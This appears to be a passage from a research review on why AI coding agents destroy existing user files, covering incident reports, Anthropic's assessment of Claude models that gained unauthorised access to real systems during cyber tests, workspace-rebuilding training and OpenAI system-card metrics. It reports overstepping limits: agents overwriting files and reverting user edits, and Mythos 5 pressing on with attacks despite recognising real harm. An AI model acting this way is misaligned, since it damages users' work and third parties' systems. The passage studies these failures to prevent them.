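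These 290 reports are not a random sample, so even coding them perfectly wouldn't give the true proportions. Claude Code has 97 reports and Codex has 61, but nobody can turn these counts into accident rates without knowing how much people used each one and how readily they complained. People are also more likely to post about a loss that is large and obvious. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. An overwritten `.env` file may go unnoticed until somebody next needs a key, and by then they may not connect the loss with the agent.

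This is reporting bias again, and it probably hides the very mistakes that matter here. Suppose that users report one in 50 dramatic deletions and one in 5,000 quiet overwrites. If the two were equally common in the reports, the quiet kind would be a hundred times as common on real computers. (The rates are invented.)

### Showing agents what they have changed

The same researchers ran an experiment, whose results don't depend on who chooses to report damage. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage, such as a formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user before proceeding in the other. Three of the projects had at most 26 lines of code each, and the command was a single readable script, so checking it first would have taken very little effort.

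The researchers then repeated the tasks on a file system they had built, which keeps changes provisional until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files have changed. Without extra prompting to look for damage, the agent recognised the problem and restored the earlier state in eight of the 11 tasks. It evidently knew that a formatter shouldn't delete documentation, but had not used that knowledge to check the command before running it.

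In one of the three failures, a setup script replaced the `.env` file and the project's configuration with default values. The agent could see from the list that the files had changed, but it still had to work out whether anyone needed the old contents. It judged the change "safe and expected for a dependency installation". One would expect that judgement from a model that had learned about installation from guides for new machines, where the defaults overwrite nothing of value. However, this is a single task, and a hurried human might have made the same judgement.

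### Taking a real system for a disposable one

An agent can also mistake the whole machine for a disposable one. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect this, since models practise in containers that developers usually delete afterwards. But the best-documented cases have a simpler explanation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Even without any expectation from training, a model could have initially believed from these instructions that nothing it touched was real. The incidents are also not independent examples, because one outside company built all four tests.

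Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases, including transcripts from many other evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's records, but it doesn't show how often models mistake real systems for simulations, because most of those runs presumably involved no real system.

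The prompt explains the initial belief better than it explains why the belief lasted. In the case of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, the model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, yet its written reasoning kept returning to the idea that this was a simulation. How much such evidence ought to change a model's mind depends on how often simulations contain it. If *e* is the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

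*P*(simulated | *e*) / *P*(real | *e*) = [*P*(simulated) / *P*(real)] × [*P*(*e* | simulated) / *P*(*e* | real)]

Suppose that the instructions make a simulation 99% likely at the start. If the evidence is a thousand times more common on real systems than in simulations, the probability of a simulation falls to about 9%. If it is only twice as common, the probability stays at 98%. (These figures, too, are invented.)

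Training could have an effect here even though the prompt set the starting belief. A model trained in many lifelike simulations may learn that lifelike details are weak evidence that a system is real. Filling training containers with convincing logs, users and old files, as the earlier sections suggested, could therefore have an unwanted side effect. Nobody appears to have measured it. Penalising damage in the containers, whether or not the model thinks they are real, might be a better remedy than making them less convincing.

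The false belief may not have driven the behaviour, though. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's actions were consistent with the model knowing that the internet was real. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, points out that the September assessment contradicts that explanation. Anthropic now calls the actions misaligned, while noting that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercise.

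When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still went ahead. This suggests that it had not acted only because it thought the system was simulated. Similarly, in CLASHBench, telling agents that other programs shared their container did little to stop them interfering. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a separate July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In these replays, the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

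## Training on workspaces rebuilt from earlier agent runs

If agents assume clean machines partly because they train on them, developers could train agents on used machines instead. Used machines are hard to get, though, because people's own computers are full of private files and a model asked to invent a workspace usually invents a neat one. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) says that generators like the one behind Endless Terminals tend to produce "small and tidy workspaces rather than real code".

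A team from Alibaba's Qwen group and Tsinghua University rebuilds workspaces from recordings of earlier agent runs. Agents can attempt new tasks in a rebuilt workspace, and a stronger model can retry the old ones, whereas a recording provides only one fixed demonstration. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of recordings. Each contains part of the original workspace, because the transcript includes the contents of any file the agent opened.

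### From a recording to a workspace

Suppose that a recorded agent was adding payments to the web shop. It read `models.py`, changed a line in `settings.py` and created `payments.py`. Terminal-Universe would rebuild the workspace in three stages:

1. *Replay.* A program goes through the agent's reads, writes and edits in order and restores each file to the earliest version in the recording. `settings.py` gets its old line back. `payments.py` stays out, because it is part of the solution.
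2. *Completion.* A second agent, running Qwen3.7-Max, receives these files and the original request. It adds whatever files and packages the task needs, without doing the task.
3. *Filtering.* Another agent inspects the result with read-only tools and judges whether it contains enough of the project for a capable agent to make a serious attempt.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 68,263 workspaces from 359,593 recordings of earlier agent runs. After they removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with their tests, the judge accepted 37,273 of about 40,200.

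The average terminal workspace held 2.9 files after replay and 22.4 after the second agent completed it, so the second agent supplied about 87% of the files. The 2.9 figure doesn't show how many files an ordinary training container holds, because replay withholds every file the recorded agent created and can't recover files that agent never opened.

### What a recording can't restore

The replayed files are the most trustworthy part of a rebuilt workspace, but they include only the files that the earlier agent chose to open. If that agent never ran `ls -a`, any hidden leftover files it missed are also missing from the rebuilt workspace.

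Overwritten files are a worse problem. Suppose the recorded agent ran `echo "DEBUG=1" > .env` and destroyed a file it had never read. The transcript shows only a write to `.env`, so a replay program would presumably treat the file as one the agent created and leave it out of the training workspace. The same command would then do no harm there. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this case, and it may be rare, but this training would need to correct that kind of mistake.

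The second agent has little reason to add clutter, because its instructions ask for files that the task clearly depends on, with consistent naming and a plausible structure. When Wu and colleagues inspected 30 completed terminal workspaces, 22 contained only supporting files relevant to the task, and eight also contained substantial material that the task didn't need. Those eight fall short of the method's own standard, but they most resemble a directory that somebody has been using. Even in those workspaces, a model learns caution from an unneeded file only if some likely command would damage it.

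Qwen3.7-Max may also assume that projects are tidy, which is the assumption the training is supposed to correct. If so, it will probably write tidy projects, and the model trained in them would learn the same assumption. Counting leftovers in the completed workspaces, training text and real directories would test this.

The workspaces differ only in their project files. They all run in a standard Ubuntu 24.04 container, which Wu and colleagues chose to save money. Replay restores files but not running programs, so the port Vite uses will be free, and no old database server will be running unless the second agent starts one.

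Most of the recorded runs may have started in clean environments. About 96% of the accepted terminal workspaces come from one collection, LFM2-Terminal, whose full name identifies it as processed fine-tuning data. The repository workspaces come from collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, in which agents worked on tasks made for training. Rebuilding these runs mainly recovers the containers that earlier developers prepared.

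Wu and colleagues suggest replaying several recorded sessions from the same workspace together, which recovers more of the workspace than any single session could. A directory rebuilt from ten sessions over a year would at least have a history, if the sessions were recorded on a machine in real use.

### A second workspace and further requests

Some of the new tasks use two workspaces, which a model pairs because one project lacks something that the other has. In one pair, the first project was an RSA encryption toolkit that could only encrypt files, the second could also decrypt them, and the agent had to add decryption to the first. Each request must leave out at least three details that the agent needs, such as the padding mode, so the agent has to find them in the second project.

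These tasks reward looking around. Typical solutions used 38 tool calls, and Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on its first attempt 49.2% of the time, compared with 20 calls and 72.3% for tasks in one workspace. But the request includes the second project's location and an instruction to consult it, so the agent practices finding information it already expects.

In the multi-round sessions, the workspace persists while a simulated user makes up to six further requests. Before the agent responds to a new requirement, a model writes hidden tests for it. After the agent responds, the earlier tests that still apply are run again. If the agent fails, the simulated user describes the symptom in ordinary language. In one session, the user first asked the agent to make a sensor program accept file paths, then to make it process new readings without starting over. When the user complained that the averages were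 about half their true values, the agent found and removed a random scaling step. Later, the user asked for the program to keep the history in its alert log, which it had been overwriting on every run.

Wu and colleagues kept 3,079 sessions, averaging 4.51 rounds each. In 69.6% of the sessions, the agent fails at some point and later repairs the failure. So from the second request on, the agent starts from existing work, some of it faulty.

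However, the agent has two advantages that the agents in SWE-Residual lacked. The simulated user reports the faults, and the agent made the earlier changes itself, so those changes are usually still in its prompt. (The median session has 126,100 tokens, and the harness summarizes a conversation only once it reaches 176,000.) An agent can learn from these sessions to keep old features working without learning to inspect a directory that someone else left behind.

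### What improved

Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max solve the new tasks, then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the solutions that passed the tests and on the multi-round sessions. They used no reinforcement learning. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on EvoCode-Bench v2, which has 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 successive requests. The EvoCode score credits a run only for requests it completes before its first failure, and a request counts if any of four runs completes it.

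| Training data | Examples | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | EvoCode-Bench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 46.2% | 6.3% |
| Single workspaces | 25,400 | 56.4% | 18.4% |
| Single workspaces and pairs | 28,900 | 58.4% | – |
| Single workspaces and sessions | 28,500 | – | 21.0% |
| All three | 32,000 | 58.1% | 20.1% |

The full mixture gained 11.9 points on the first benchmark and 13.8 on the second. Persistent sessions account for little of the second gain, since the model reached 18.4% without them. They had more effect on the share of individual checks passed, which rose from 67.8% to 71.9% with single workspaces and to 76.9% with sessions added.

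Wu and colleagues also compared three ways of doubling the number of examples in a set of 17,558 workspaces, each with one task and one solution. Training on the original set gave a score of 53.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Adding new workspaces raised the score to 56.0%, while adding a second task to each workspace gave 53.8% and adding a second solution to each task gave 53.9%.

This is weak evidence that variety in starting conditions matters. Results varied by about three points between test runs, so the 2.2-point gap between new workspaces and new tasks could be chance, even with six runs each. New workspaces also bring new subject matter, and the comparison did not vary the amount of clutter.

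Much of the overall gain probably came from the teacher, Qwen3.7-Max. Fine-tuning on the original recordings lowered the average score across two harnesses from 47.0% to 36.7%, whereas fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions to the same tasks raised it to 52.1%. There was no control in which the same teacher solved tasks in small, tidy, generated workspaces, so the results can't show that rebuilding workspaces was responsible for the gain.

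One result suggests that choosing training data by benchmark score could lead developers to discard useful examples. When Wu and colleagues skipped the completion stage, the teacher often found files missing and repaired the workspace before starting the task. Those transcripts show an agent discovering that the workspace isn't what the request implied, which is close to the behaviour that agents lack. Training on them gave a Terminal-Bench score of 48.7%, compared with 52.9% for transcripts from completed workspaces.

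Nobody has measured whether the trained model checks its workspace more often than the original. The published results include success rates, but not how often the model lists a directory before writing to it or how many existing files it leaves intact. An easy first test would be to run both models on the web shop with an old `.env` file in place.

### Simulators with random settings

Robotics researchers have long faced a similar problem. A robot trained in a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's exact friction or lighting and then fail in a real room. The usual remedy, summarized in *AgentRobustBench* (2026), is domain randomization, which was in use by 2017. Researchers draw such settings from a wide range during training so that real conditions are less likely to fall outside it. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes multiplying the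 stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3.0, and *InternData-A1* (2025) describes changing the lights, rooms and objects and shifting the camera by up to 5 cm. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), randomization has worked for robot arms, walking robots, self-driving cars and indoor drones.

In symbols, let ξ stand for the simulator's settings and *R*(π, ξ) for the reward that a policy π earns under them. Ordinary training fixes ξ, while domain randomization looks for the policy that maximizes

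E[*R*(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution *D*

For an agent at a terminal, ξ would include whether a `.env` file exists, which ports are in use and which version of Django is installed.

A policy can score well on this objective by finding out the current settings or by acting in a way that works under all possible settings. For example, an agent can run `ls -a` first, or it can always write its configuration to a new, uniquely named file, which preserves the old keys even if the agent never learns they exist. Either behavior would be an improvement, so an experiment should count surviving files as well as checks.

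The analogy fails in one important respect, since a robot that misjudges friction drops the object and loses the reward. An agent that overwrites a `.env` file can still be rewarded because most verifiers don't check for that.

### Distracting text, faulty tools and lived-in computers

Several groups have applied randomization to language-model agents, mostly by changing what the agent reads. Liu, Guan and colleagues (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one text world at a time (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle or a household) and tested it on others. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to the agent's observations, such as a monitor in the house showing a shopping page.

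For a model first trained on example transcripts, success in unfamiliar worlds was higher by a relative 7.0% after training in the household, 33.4% after the shop and 5.7% after the puzzle. Most of this gain came from preventing losses in performance, since reinforcement learning in one world usually made the model worse at the others.

However, this kind of clutter could teach agents the wrong lesson about leftover files. The added text never matters, so agents do best by ignoring it. An old `.env` file is also irrelevant to building a shop until a command overwrites it. An agent practiced at filtering out irrelevant details might be more likely to ignore the file, much as agents ignored `solution.sh`. Attempts to train attention to the unexpected did not work in that case. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar training set, which surrounds questions with irrelevant documents and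 chat messages.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with simulated users who were vague or inconsistent and tools that returned errors, truncated results or wrong information. They began with clean runs and added noise as the model learned to handle it, up to half of the 64 attempts at each task. They scored clean and noisy attempts separately so that an attempt wasn't penalized for its harder conditions.

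On a food-delivery test with noise, a small model trained this way succeeded in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 16.0% after similar training without noise. On the clean version, the two success rates were 22.3% and 21.3%. A model trained with noise in every attempt did worse than both, with 13.3% on the noisy test and 14.8% on the clean one, so a developer who filled every container with faults might well make an agent worse. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training for a much larger model, again with gradually increasing noise.

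The model trained with noise didn't clearly check more. On noisy retail tasks, it averaged 11.4 tool calls, compared with 13.7 for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. These counts include calls that weren't checks, and part of the difference may be that the model made fewer useless repeat calls. The noise also changed only what the tools reported, not the underlying data. Learning to cope with false reports about a database is different from learning that it may already contain someone else's records.

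In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had models invent 1,000 users and plan a computer for each. Each plan included folders, naming habits, a level of tidiness and a list of files that build on one another. Models then wrote the files in order, so that a revised spreadsheet derives from its first draft. An agent worked on each computer for more than 2,000 turns on average, on projects that would take a person about a month. Ge and colleagues report that lessons from these runs significantly improved agents' performance on office tasks.

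An agent on such a computer has good reason to look around, because otherwise it may use last year's figures. But models wrote these files too, and the published example is a financial adviser with "high tidiness" and little clutter in the downloads folder. The leftover files are also mostly office documents, which an agent may misread but is less likely to destroy when it follows a setup routine.

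*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six training websites, including an email service and a calendar, that are already filled with coherent data, such as messages in the inbox. Like the used-looking servers in unix-ctf, they reset to the same state for every run.

### Rewarding agents for leaving a user's work alone

OpenAI has come closest to training models directly not to destroy other people's work. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had another model play a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. An agent that assumed nobody else was using the workspace would be wrong, and could miss the reward by reverting the user's edits.

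OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares three models, on scales where 1 is best.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Preserves the user's work while undoing its own | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Undoes its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test but did worse than its predecessor at telling its own changes from the user's during a clean-up. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained on that situation, scored higher at preserving the user's work. This suggests that a model learns to protect other people's work in the circumstances it has practised and doesn't easily apply that training to others. The evidence is only tentative, because the three models differ in many other ways. Training copies of one model with and without the simulated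 user would be a firmer test.

Agents still have difficulty protecting existing work while finishing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that places user changes and data where the agent is likely to overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to avoid overwriting such work even without extra instructions to be careful, scored 0.83 for leaving it intact, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in realistic computer environments, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.
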